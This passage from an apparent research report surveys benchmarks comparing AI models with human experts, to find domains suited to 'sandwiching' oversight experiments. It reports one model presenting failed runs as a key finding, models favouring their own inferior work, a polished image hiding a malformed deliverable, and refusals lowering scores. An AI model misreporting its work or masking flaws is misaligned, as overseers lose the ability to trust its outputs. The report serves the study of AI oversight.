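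The programming set contains 648 competition problems. Half come with working code, and half with code in which GPT-4 inserted a bug that it then failed to detect. GPT-4 also wrote one argument for and one against each piece of code, and two programmers marked the errors in these arguments. The set therefore supports tests of whether the code works, whether an argument about it is right, and what is wrong with an argument that has the right conclusion but bad reasoning.

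The detection score is F1, which here means

> F1 = 2 × sound solutions accepted / (2 × sound solutions accepted + flawed solutions accepted + sound solutions rejected)

A perfect judge scores 1. The score for naming errors is the share of flawed solutions whose error the judge described correctly. The table gives the expert score and the best score among eight models from 2024 and 2025.

| Dataset | Detection, expert | Detection, best model | Naming, expert | Naming, best model |
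|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Surgery | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.819 |
| Law | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.587 | 0.819 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.548 | 0.937 | 0.344 | 0.804 |
| Science | – | 0.799 | 0.785 (stand-in) | 0.691 |
| Mathematics and physics | – | 0.872 | 0.905 (stand-in) | 0.874 |
| Code | 0.984 | 0.981 | – | – |
| Arguments about code | 0.890 | 0.970 | 0.596 | 0.768 |
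| Right verdict, bad reasons | – | – | 0.264 | 0.401 |

"Expert" means something different from row to row. For Lojban and law, it is one additional expert, and for surgery, it is the majority vote of three additional clinicians. For the medical questions, one outside clinician judged each answer. For code, it is the second programmer, scored against the first. The two stand-in figures measure how well o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, located the first error when it had the correct and flawed solutions side by side with labels. They suggest how much room models had to improve, but not how well a scientist would do.

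No human score is clearly higher than the best model's. The expert leads in four detection rows by less than two points, and the three-point lead in naming surgical errors is based on 39 flawed sentences.

Lojban had looked like a much better domain, because it was the only dataset in the first version of *FindTheFlaws*, from March 2025, on which every model fell significantly short of the expert. The best model scores were 0.765 for detection and 0.715 for naming, 15 or 16 points below the expert. The researchers next tested a version of o3 dated 18 days after that paper, and it scored 0.903 for detection and 0.866 for naming. All the other models remained significantly below the expert.

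The expert's small remaining lead in detection may come from the choice of sentences. The expert judged 181 sentences, 54% of them flawed, while the models judged 1,047, 62% of them flawed. F1 tends to fall as the share of flawed sentences rises, because there are more of them to accept by mistake. The expert accepted 82 of the 83 sound sentences and 13 of the 98 flawed ones. At those rates, the expert would have scored about 0.90 on the models' mix of sentences, about the same as o3.

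A stronger expert might have scored higher. The main reviewer of the Lojban arguments had used the language since 2009, chaired the committee that defines it, and produced its longest translated text, but could not take the test after helping to write the answer key. In a community this small, the people best able to write the answer key are also the people whose scores would be most useful in a screening test.

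The answers were also less clear-cut than Lojban's strict grammar would suggest. The second reviewer argued that neither sentence was grammatical in 18 of the 48 questions, because both broke certain rules of sentence construction. The main reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking these rules makes a sentence ungrammatical, and stood by the official answers. The researchers left those 18 questions out of the main analysis. The two reviewers agreed on 84% of all the Lojban sentences, including those from the disputed questions.

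The medical row shows the opposite result, with the clinicians far behind. They accepted 57 of the 62 sound answers but also 89 of the 160 flawed ones, so they were right 58% of the time. Rejecting every answer without reading it would have been right 72% of the time. The clinicians probably did badly partly because the researchers selected questions on which GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer. The questions also follow American practice, but most of the clinicians who annotated the set worked in Britain, and even these annotators agreed with the official answers only 51 to 59% of the time. *FindTheFlaws* acknowledges that a panel of clinicians might have done better than one. The result is good evidence that a single doctor is a poor reference for such questions, but weaker evidence that models judge medical reasoning better than the best doctors do.

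### Translating existing constructed languages

Judging explanations of Lojban grammar is a narrow skill, and experts might still outperform models at using the language. *ConlangBench*, from August 2026, tests how well models translate between English and 21 constructed languages. Jeong and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and scored them from 0 to 100 by how much the letters and words of each translation overlapped with those of a reference translation.

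Vocabulary made the biggest difference. Interlingua, like many other languages designed for international use, borrows its words from natural languages, so its word for "dignity" is *dignitate*. Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya have mostly invented words. The ten models with downloadable weights averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabulary, but only 14.5 from those with invented vocabulary. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2, respectively. More exposure during training correlated with higher scores only for the borrowed vocabularies, so the models seem to have relied on resemblances to other languages they were trained on. Lojban's words also come from natural languages, but its designers changed them so much that the resemblance is slight.

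GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash generally did better than the other models, but their results on Toki Pona show how much a language's design matters. Together they averaged 52.1 translating into it and 34.5 translating out of it, whereas for most languages translating into English is easier. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so a writer might express "hovercraft" as something like "water-moving house", and a translator then has to guess what the writer meant.

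These scores understate what the models can do, because Jeong and colleagues ran them with extended reasoning switched off. Training also helped a lot. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on about a million tokens of translations for each of eight languages, which took about seven hours in total on a single processor.

| Language | Into it, before | Into it, after | Out of it, before | Out of it, after |
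|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 68.3 | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |

For Klingon and Quenya, the scores hardly moved during the first 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply. A team that tried a little fine-tuning and saw no improvement could easily conclude that the model had reached its limit.

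The main results include no human scores, so they don't show whether there is an expert gap. An expert would probably score below 100, because two good translations of the same sentence can use different words. When the four linguistics students who helped develop Camlang (described below) translated the same English sentences into it, their final versions overlapped by only about 63% on a similar measure of shared words. So a Lojban score of 43.5 could be closer to expert level than it looks. To find out, a team would need several fluent speakers to translate the same sentences as the model, and others to grade all the translations without knowing who produced them.

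### A language that nobody has published

Another approach is to give the model a language it cannot have seen, along with a description of it. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) cites earlier work on this, including a 2024 benchmark by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues in which models learn to translate a new language from one grammar book. That work showed that models can translate to and from a natural language with very few resources. Reference material also helped in *ConlangBench*, where a word list for each sentence raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores for translating into English by 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 points for borrowed ones.

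Grammar books and dictionaries of rare languages are often online, so a model tested on a natural language may have trained on the book it is supposed to be learning from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point this out in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, giving Kalamang as an example. They therefore invented a language, Camlang, and did not release its full grammar book or dictionary.

Every feature of Camlang exists in some natural language, but its designers know of no natural language that combines them in the same way. Its vowels have to match within a word, as in Turkish, and its consonants change at certain boundaries, as in Welsh. One word can express a whole clause. The word for "when you are answering" has seven parts, none of them in its dictionary form. The four students translated texts into the language over three rounds, and the designers repaired the grammar wherever the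 translations showed that a rule was missing or unclear. The result was a grammar book of 453 sentences and a dictionary of 1,511 entries.

The test consists of 47 everyday multiple-choice questions, such as how a cat could get to another continent, translated into Camlang. Each has six options, so guessing would score 17%. With the grammar book and dictionary, a first-year linguistics student at Oxford got 87% right and took about eleven minutes per question. With the same material, GPT-5 got 47% right and took under two minutes per question. OpenAI's o3 also got 47%, DeepSeek-R1 40% and GPT-4o 21%. On the English versions, the student scored 91% and GPT-5 96%, so the difficulty came from Camlang rather than the questions themselves.

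GPT-5's score fell to 43% and o3's to 28% when they had search tools instead of the whole book in their prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that searches failed because the dictionary lists stems, while the questions contain heavily altered forms. Elicitation problems like this can make experts appear to outperform models. A program that reduced each word to its stem before searching might have raised the scores.

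Liu and colleagues also checked the written reasoning behind correct answers. By the strictest standard, the student analysed 26 of the 47 questions correctly and completely, while GPT-5, with the book in its prompt, did so for none. When they also accepted incomplete reasoning that contained no misunderstanding, the student's count rose to 32 and GPT-5's to 14. GPT-5 often seems to have guessed the meaning of a question from a few words it could identify. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may just reflect how much each wrote down.

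A 40-point lead is very large. With 47 questions, its margin of error is about 17 points, but that covers only the choice of questions. The human score comes from one person, a linguistics student at Oxford, who is probably better at this than most people. Nobody can tell from one score whether a second student would have got 87% or 60%.

It is also unclear which role this student would play in a sandwiching experiment. The student spent eleven minutes a question with a grammar book, as a capable learner would, while the experts are the people who designed the language. The non-experts would be people without the book, who could do little better than guess. These groups satisfied both inequalities in 2025, if the designers could do at least as well as the student.

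GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. Anyone who wants to use Camlang should first test a current model on the same 47 questions. This takes little effort because the human score already exists. But each test sends the grammar book to the company that runs the model, which makes the language less secret.

### Puzzles about unfamiliar languages

Linguistics olympiads are competitions for secondary school students. In a typical problem, contestants get some sentences in a language they have almost certainly never seen, with translations, and have to translate new ones. They don't need to know any linguistics, because the examples contain everything needed to solve the problem.

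However, a model may already have some knowledge of the language. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore disguised the spelling in 82 problems from the UK olympiad. They swapped letters using rules written for each problem, so that the reasoning stayed the same. In a Turkish problem, for example, the vowel in the suffix meaning "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. Swapping vowels at random would have hidden this pattern, so they moved the vowels only in matching pairs.

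The best models got about 59% of the answers right with the original spelling and at most 48% with the disguised spelling. The drop reflects both prior knowledge and the strange spelling itself, which makes a puzzle harder for anyone. In a randomised trial with 172 people on six of the easier problems, scores were 5.7% lower with the disguised versions. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, scored only 31% on the hardest level. Khouja and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning remained an open challenge.

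The results of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad were very different. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave models the five problems of the individual contest, which nobody outside the competition's organisation had seen. Members of the official jury graded the answers and explanations with the marking scheme they used for the students. At least two jurors marked each problem, without knowing which system had produced the solution.

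| | Jury score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 |
| *Lowest gold medal* | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 |
| *Lowest silver medal* | 58.4 |
| *Lowest honourable mention* | 35.3 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 |
| Best small model entered in the public challenge | 5.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Prior knowledge of the languages does not seem to explain this result. When Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background information, the model's automatically calculated score fell by three points, well within the margin of error.

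The jurors still found weaknesses. The models sometimes gave contradictory analyses of the same pattern in different parts of a problem, partly because the researchers had asked for a separate explanation of each part. Their rules were often more complicated than the students'. In Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, no model identified a marker that appears in verbs about the more distant past. Claude scored lowest on the problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, also from Papua New Guinea, earning 10.5 points, compared with 15.5 to 19 on each of the others.

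Three of the 255 students beat the best model, but this doesn't establish an expert gap, because picking the top three after the contest favours people just as keeping only the best of several human attempts would. A fair comparison would use new problems to test the people who did best on earlier ones. Adult specialists might score higher than students.

Even so, the jury can grade a solver that is better at such puzzles than its members, because problem setters start from a known grammar and write the solution before anyone attempts the puzzle. Puzzles are therefore a good source of trusted answers, even though humans no longer clearly outperform models on them.

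### Why inventing another language does not help

Inventing a new language whenever models catch up with the last one prevents them from recalling answers, but it may not keep human experts ahead. The olympiad problems were also new, and Claude Opus 4.8 still reached gold-medal level.

Nobody has grown up with a month-old language or spent years using it, so almost everything there is to know about it is in its grammar book and dictionary, and the model can be given both. Any lead that people still have must then come from being better at learning rules from a text and applying them. Because this skill is general, a model that matches people at it in one new language should also match them in the next. Inventing another language would then give researchers only test items that have not leaked.

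The olympiad does not prove that models have reached this point. Its problems require finding a few rules in a small set of examples, while Camlang requires keeping track of a whole grammar book of interacting rules, so a model could excel at the first and still make mistakes in the second. But a 40-point lead over GPT-5 is a weak basis for planning an experiment with a model from late 2026.

Building a language out of rare grammatical patterns might give experts an advantage over models for a while. Taguchi and Sproat asked models to rearrange 45 English sentences to fit nine different sets of grammatical rules, and found that models handled common patterns noticeably better than rare ones. However, experts would gain an advantage only if rare patterns hurt their performance less than the model's, and nobody has shown that they do. The designers would also have to apply the unfamiliar rules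 without mistakes to produce the reference answers. Taguchi and Sproat point out that, in principle, a rare word order is no harder to produce than a common one. Models seem to struggle with rare patterns because they encounter them so seldom, and training on artificial examples might fix this.

People could also practise the language until they know more than the book contains, but they would produce texts in it, and a model can be trained on those texts. Qwen3.5-9B's score for translating English into Lojban rose by more than 34 points after training on about a million tokens. The researchers could keep the texts or part of the grammar from the model, but the experts' lead would then come from that restriction.

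Of the three situations, an existing language with a community is the most likely to still offer an expert gap, because its experienced speakers know things that nobody has fully written down, such as which of two grammatical sentences sounds natural. Even there, o3 matched one Lojban expert at judging explanations in 2025. A team that wants to try should check that experts still lead in writing and in judging idiomatic usage, since a parser settles questions of grammar. However, experts are also more likely to disagree about the answer where the rules leave room for experience to matter, a problem the *FindTheFlaws* reviewers had with 18 of their 48 questions.

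## Specialised professional work

Professional work has far more experts than any constructed language, and many of them already judge other people's work for a living. As of late 2026, experts still outperform AI models at open-ended jobs that end in a finished product, such as a research plan or a 3D model. Their lead has mostly disappeared on self-contained questions and on office work where the brief supplies everything needed.

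### Epoch AI's test of its own work

The most recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI and has tried to automate its own jobs. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's regular work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The resulting article, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

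Epoch had run a similar round in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new hire, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch scored each output by the share of requirements it met, using the same list it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

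Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the October round, with 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or returned every output if an employee had submitted it.

Two of the failures differ in how well they would test an oversight method. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A non-expert who couldn't design the experiment could still uncover this mistake by asking why so many runs produced no answer, so a good oversight method might bring out this kind of error. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still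 produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer drew a clean and simple one. Most people can see clutter without help, so this error would test an oversight method much less.

In November, the models still struggled to pick out the key findings in their research, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They came closest to human work when analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an example of such research, an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

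The contractor result shows how much the expert gap depends on whom a team hires. A team would have measured a gap of about zero on this task if it had used contractors as its experts, and a positive gap if it had used employees. But few people do such work, and outsiders often cannot find out a site's true capacity, so the reference would be the judgement of a handful of employees.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A team therefore can't save money by letting a model decide whether its own version or the expert's is better. The preference also makes it less reliable for non-expert overseers to ask the model to compare its draft with alternatives.

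Epoch's test is good evidence that employees are ahead, but it does not measure by how much. The 100% is a standard, and nobody has reported how often employees reach it on a first attempt. An employee's first draft would probably miss some of the requirements too, so the 18 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and the standard may overstate the employees' lead. The average also covers only 11 tasks. If a model's scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on that average is about 12 points. To use this kind of work, a team would have several employees do the tasks in a single attempt, then mix their work with the models' before grading it.

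### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work with somewhat older models. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, in 23 categories from architecture to audio. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The freelancers reported a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the model's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of the model's deliverables that pass.

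When the index was released in 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Part of the increase comes from better elicitation. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, compared with $30 for the models tested at launch.

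The freelancer scores 100% by definition, because the freelancer's deliverable is the standard. Another professional with the same brief would sometimes produce work the evaluators liked less. If the evaluators accepted a second freelancer's work on 60% of the projects, the expert gap would be 44 points instead of 84, which would still be wide enough for a sandwiching experiment.

The 94.4% agreement between evaluators that Scale Labs reports is also less informative than it looks. Nearly all of the deliverables failed at that time, so evaluators who each accepted 3% at random would have agreed almost as often.

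The models' success rate was no lower on projects that had taken people longer. The models could not do some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A team choosing tasks therefore has no reason to assume that experts outperform models only on long projects, and short ones cost far less to test.

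Whether non-experts could oversee this work depends on which flaws it contains. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that evaluators must be able to judge the output by looking at it, so most projects involve images, video or other media. Among the models tested at launch, 46% of failures involved poor quality, often at the level of a child's work, and 36% involved incomplete deliverables, such as truncated videos. Laypeople can notice many such faults, so finding them is weak evidence that an oversight method works.

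Newer models make subtler mistakes. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. An overseer who looked only at the picture would approve the work, though anyone who opened the 3D file would see the problem. Claude Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded shape that a professional would not deliver. Flaws like this are the most useful for sandwiching because a non-expert can open every file and still miss them.

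The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the model's. It tuned the agent on four older systems until the agent accepted about 3% of their work, as the human evaluators had. The agent then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, two to three times the human figures. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so a team could use such an agent to compare two setups during elicitation. The team could not use it to measure the expert gap, because the agent's error was larger than the score it was measuring.

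### Office tasks and other professional benchmarks

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, looks much less favourable to experts. Models produce the kind of documents, spreadsheets and presentations that professionals produce, and other professionals compare each model's version with an expert's without knowing which is which. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reported that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts. For the same article, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had the best available agents attempt three tasks from his own job, and they failed all three.

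The two results are compatible because a GDPval task comes with a brief and the relevant files, whereas Ho's work depends on knowing what Epoch has already published, what its readers expect and which sources to trust. Parity on GDPval suggests that, at least without screening, a team should not expect experts to outperform models on well-specified office work. It does not show whether experts who do outperform models know more about their workplace or have better judgement.

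Models also score low on several other tests, but a low score doesn't show that experts would do better. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and materials science, on which the best model scored 12% in early November. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on the benchmark's 206 tasks, which came from 14 specialised suppliers. If chip designers also failed most of the chip design tasks within the time allowed, oversight could do little to improve the result. A team would have to give the tasks to specialists to find out whether they outperform the models.

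Agents' Last Exam, a broad test of agents on professional tasks, has the same problem, and its scores also vary with the setup. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% for Claude Fable 5 on the tasks it answered itself, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. OpenAI has reported 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. Without an expert score on the same tasks, neither figure for Claude Fable 5 shows whether experts or the model are ahead, and the difference between the two figures is larger than most gaps between experts and models that a team could hope to find.

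Refusals can distort the comparison even more. Claude Fable 5 declines some scientific questions because of Anthropic's safety policies. The testing company Vals AI measured its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, as 55.6% when refusals counted as failures and 93.2% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the declined questions. Experts who scored 70% would appear 14 points ahead by the first measure and 23 points behind by the second. A team should report refusals separately and never count them as evidence that experts know more.

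In *FindTheFlaws*, the best models roughly matched or beat the experts on short problems in medicine and law. A team that wants to work in either field should look for tasks that depend on more than a page of text, such as following a patient's treatment over months or drafting a contract for a particular client.

### The missing-context test

On tasks like these, experts may outperform a model only because they have more information. Suppose engineers and a model both try to find out why a company's website has gone down. The engineers know which alarm goes off every Monday for no reason, and which program a colleague changed the night before. A model that sees only the error messages will do worse, however well it reasons. Experimenters can test for this by giving the model the files, conventions and history that the experts have, and checking whether the experts still do better. If they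 don't, their lead came from access to information rather than greater skill.

The team can start by having the experts work through a few practice items and write down, as they go, everything they consult or rely on, such as templates, earlier decisions, a client's preferences and messages from colleagues. The team collects this material in a folder and runs the model on the test items with and without it. It also gives the folder to outside experts who have the same training but have never worked for that company or client.

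The following invented scores are for tax advisers who look for mistakes in clients' tax returns.

| Who | What they have | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own advisers | The folder and years with the clients | 88% |
| Outside advisers | The folder | 86% |
| Model | The folder | 84% |
| Model | Only the tax returns | 62% |

Most of the firm's advisers' 26-point lead over the model appears to come from the folder. The folder alone raises the model's score by 22 points, and outside advisers with the same material score only 2 points higher than the model. This domain would be useless for sandwiching unless the team withheld the folder from the model. If the model had scored 66% with the folder, the outside advisers would have led by 20 points with the same information, which would be good evidence of skill.

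The test includes outside advisers to check whether the folder is complete. If they had scored 70% while the firm's own advisers scored 88%, the firm's advisers would know something important that the folder lacked. It might be a document that nobody thought to include, which the team can add before repeating the test, or something the firm's advisers have never written down.

The test can overstate or understate the experts' lead. If the folder is large and badly organised, the model may fail to find what it needs, as GPT-5 and o3 apparently did when they had to search the Camlang grammar. The team can check for this by asking the model simple factual questions about the folder's contents. If the folder contains a finished version of the work, the model can copy it, and the experts' lead disappears even if the model couldn't have done the work itself. When the team measures the novice gap,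 the non-experts need the folder too. Otherwise the model may seem better than them only because it has read more about the client.

Epoch's October round comes close to completing half of this test. The models had the context a new hire would get, including many examples of the graphic style, and still fell short, so missing files are unlikely to explain the whole human lead. But Epoch's employees know more about its work than a new hire does. The other half of the test would give the same tasks and context to qualified people who have never worked at Epoch.

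Experts can seem to outperform a model only because it uses software clumsily, just as they can when it lacks information. A model may know how a floor plan should look but be unable to draw it in an architect's program. To check for this, the team could have a person who knows the program but not architecture carry out the model's instructions. If the plans then match those drawn by architects, the experts' lead came from operating the program. Such leads are also fragile, because models are getting better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

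### What makes a niche suitable

A niche that passes the missing-context test is usable only if the team can recruit enough skilled people, those people agree on what good work is, and the model already does better than laypeople.

Experts are easier to recruit from occupations with many independent practitioners, such as designers, translators, accountants and engineers. Employees of a single organisation may be better at its work, as Epoch's were, but a research team cannot replace them or test whether others would score the same. Researchers with a finished but unpublished paper are another option, because they have spent months on the exact question and the model can't look up their answer. They may favour their own approach, though, so at least one other specialist should grade the work with them.

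Specialists find it harder to agree where judgement matters most, as in choosing which experiment to run. The team can often get more agreement by asking narrower questions. For example, specialists can say whether a proposed experiment could distinguish between two named explanations, instead of grading the whole research plan. However, the narrower question leaves out part of what makes a plan good.

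Agreement on outcomes is not enough to make a domain suitable, either. In the card game Slay the Spire, everyone agrees on whether a player has won, and Mantell and Stewart report that top players win an estimated 85% of runs at the highest difficulty, against 20% for the best model. This human lead is much clearer than any in professional work. But the game supplies the score, so it is unsuitable for the same reason as Go.

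The third condition can fail even when the expert gap is large. Professional benchmarks compare models with professionals and rarely with laypeople, so a team has to measure the gap between models and novices itself. That gap is probably wide in technical crafts such as 3D modelling, because most people could not produce a usable file in a day, but it may be small in writing or simple design. If models cannot transcribe music at all, they have no lead over novices in that task, and the team would have to wait for a better model.

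The table applies these conditions to the kinds of work discussed above. The last column is a judgement about what is most likely to spoil an experiment.

| Work | Evidence on who leads | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data centres | Employees ahead, contractors level with two models | Few experts, and true values often unknown |
| Designing experiments | Epoch's employees ahead | Specialists may disagree |
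| Charts in a house style | Epoch's designer ahead | Laypeople can see many of the flaws |
| 3D models and technical drawings | Freelancers far ahead in July 2026 | Part of the lead may lie in using the software |
| Well-specified office documents | Parity by early 2026 | Probably no expert gap |
| Short medical and legal problems | Models level or ahead | No expert gap |

Technical drawings and 3D models look the most promising of these. Many freelancers do such work, laypeople can't see some of the flaws, and an engineer can check dimensions and fit against the brief. The team should still define the niche narrowly, because a model can do well on some tasks in a category and fail at others. In the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, although the same model failed at more demanding graphics.

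### What it costs

Suppose a team wants three experts to judge each of 200 items, and each judgement takes 45 minutes at $150 an hour.

> 200 items × 3 experts × 0.75 hours × $150 = $67,500

This buys 450 hours of work. As calculated earlier, 200 paired items can be enough to measure a 10-point gap to within about 5 points. If three non-experts also spend 45 minutes each on every item, at $20 an hour, they add $9,000. Running the model can cost more. At the Remote Labor Index's limit of $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, one attempt at 200 projects could cost up to $30,000.

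The same $67,500 can pay for three experts who each judge all 200 items, or for 15 experts who each judge 40. The second option shows much better how much experts differ, and each expert works 30 hours instead of 150, which is easier to fit around a job. The team can also save money by having two experts judge every item and a third judge only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the items, the total falls to $49,500. The third expert should also get a few undisputed items, so that they don't know which items were disputed.

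These figures are for judging work, which usually costs much less than doing it. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $633, so having three new freelancers complete each of 200 projects would cost about $380,000. A team that needs to know how well experts do the work themselves should therefore choose short tasks.

The type of answer affects the budget even more. If each item has one right answer, experts can write the key once and the team can reuse it for every oversight method it tries. When the answer is a design or a report, experts have to judge new work for each method. Comparing the model alone with two oversight methods would require them to judge three sets of 200 outputs, at a cost of $202,500. Tasks where experts look for known mistakes in a finished piece of work avoid most of this expense, because the list of mistakes stays the same.

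It makes sense to spend a small part of the budget on a pilot first. Three experts can judge 30 items for about $10,000. If they score 85% and the model scores 70%, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 points, even with paired scores that correlate at 0.5. That is too wide to confirm that the experts are ahead, but a pilot this size is usually enough to discover that the experts disagree with each other, that the model already makes almost no mistakes, or that the items take two hours instead of 45 minutes.

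## Tacit and craft knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use reliably but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend out of a crowd but could not describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same.

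The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from writing it down:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. In the 1980s, the Japanese company Matsushita struggled to make a home bread machine knead properly. One of its developers, Ikuko Tanaka, became an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. It took the team another year to build a machine that did the same.
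- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is bodily skill. A welder keeps the torch at the right distance from the metal without being able to say how. Scientists might one day describe the movement exactly, but reading the description would not turn anyone into a welder.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. A tailor knows how closely a jacket should fit to look right to customers in a particular place and decade. According to Collins, nobody knows how to make this kind explicit.

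### Why it might outlast other expert leads

Language models learn largely from text, which leaves out knowledge that nobody has written down. Experts should therefore keep their lead longer in a craft than in a subject with good textbooks. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist, makes a similar argument about coding invoices, which depends on office conventions that don't appear on the invoices. But the essay points out that every correction an accountant makes to the model's work is new training data, so the experts' lead may shrink as they use the model.

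Knowledge that is missing from text may exist in another form. Public datasets contain few brain scans, partly because the images can show a patient's face, but hospitals have plenty. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) describes a model trained inside a hospital on scans from routine care. Factories likewise keep inspection photos, sensor readings and repair logs. In such cases, experts keep their lead because the data are private, and the owner can make them available for training.

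Developers can also pay experts to explain what they do. This works best for relational knowledge, as it did for Matsushita. Jiang, Li and colleagues tried it with factory inspection in *MMAD* (2024). Experts used a language model to help summarise what normal and defective examples of each product look like, and the researchers gave these notes to the models they were testing. The notes helped somewhat, but the models still had trouble seeing fine details and comparing images.

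Finally, a model doesn't need an explanation if it can learn from outcomes. Given enough photographs of welds and a record of which ones broke, it could learn to predict failures without anyone describing what a bad weld looks like. Outcome records are scarce in many crafts. A team that creates them for a sandwiching experiment should keep them private, because they are also good training data.

### Judgement instead of bodily skill

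Bodily skills are useless for sandwiching because models have no lead over laypeople in them, even though experts far outperform both. In welding, for example, a chatbot cannot lay a weld and most people can't either, so there is no novice gap and nothing to supervise. A chatbot could give a layperson written instructions, but the result would depend mostly on how steady the layperson's hands were.

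The usable cases are judgements about things a model can perceive, such as a photographed weld, a medical scan, an engine recording or a draft garment pattern. An experienced pattern cutter may see from the flat pieces that a sleeve will pull across the back, and sewing the garment would test that prediction. The experts should judge the same file as the model, because a mechanic standing next to an engine can also feel it vibrate, and any advantage from that comes from extra information rather than skill.

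Perception is still a weak point for many models. *ABRA* (2026) tests how well AI agents operate the software that radiologists use to view scans. When given the findings, nine of the ten models completed at least 84% of the annotation tasks. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, none completed more than 25%, so their difficulty had little to do with operating the software. However, a model with weak perception can do worse than laypeople as well as experts.

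### Reading medical scans

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models. Two other radiologists had chosen cases with a single diagnosis that the image alone could establish, so the human readers had no patient history that the models lacked. Each person and model gave one diagnosis per case. Graders who did not know whose answers they were reading awarded a full point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer.

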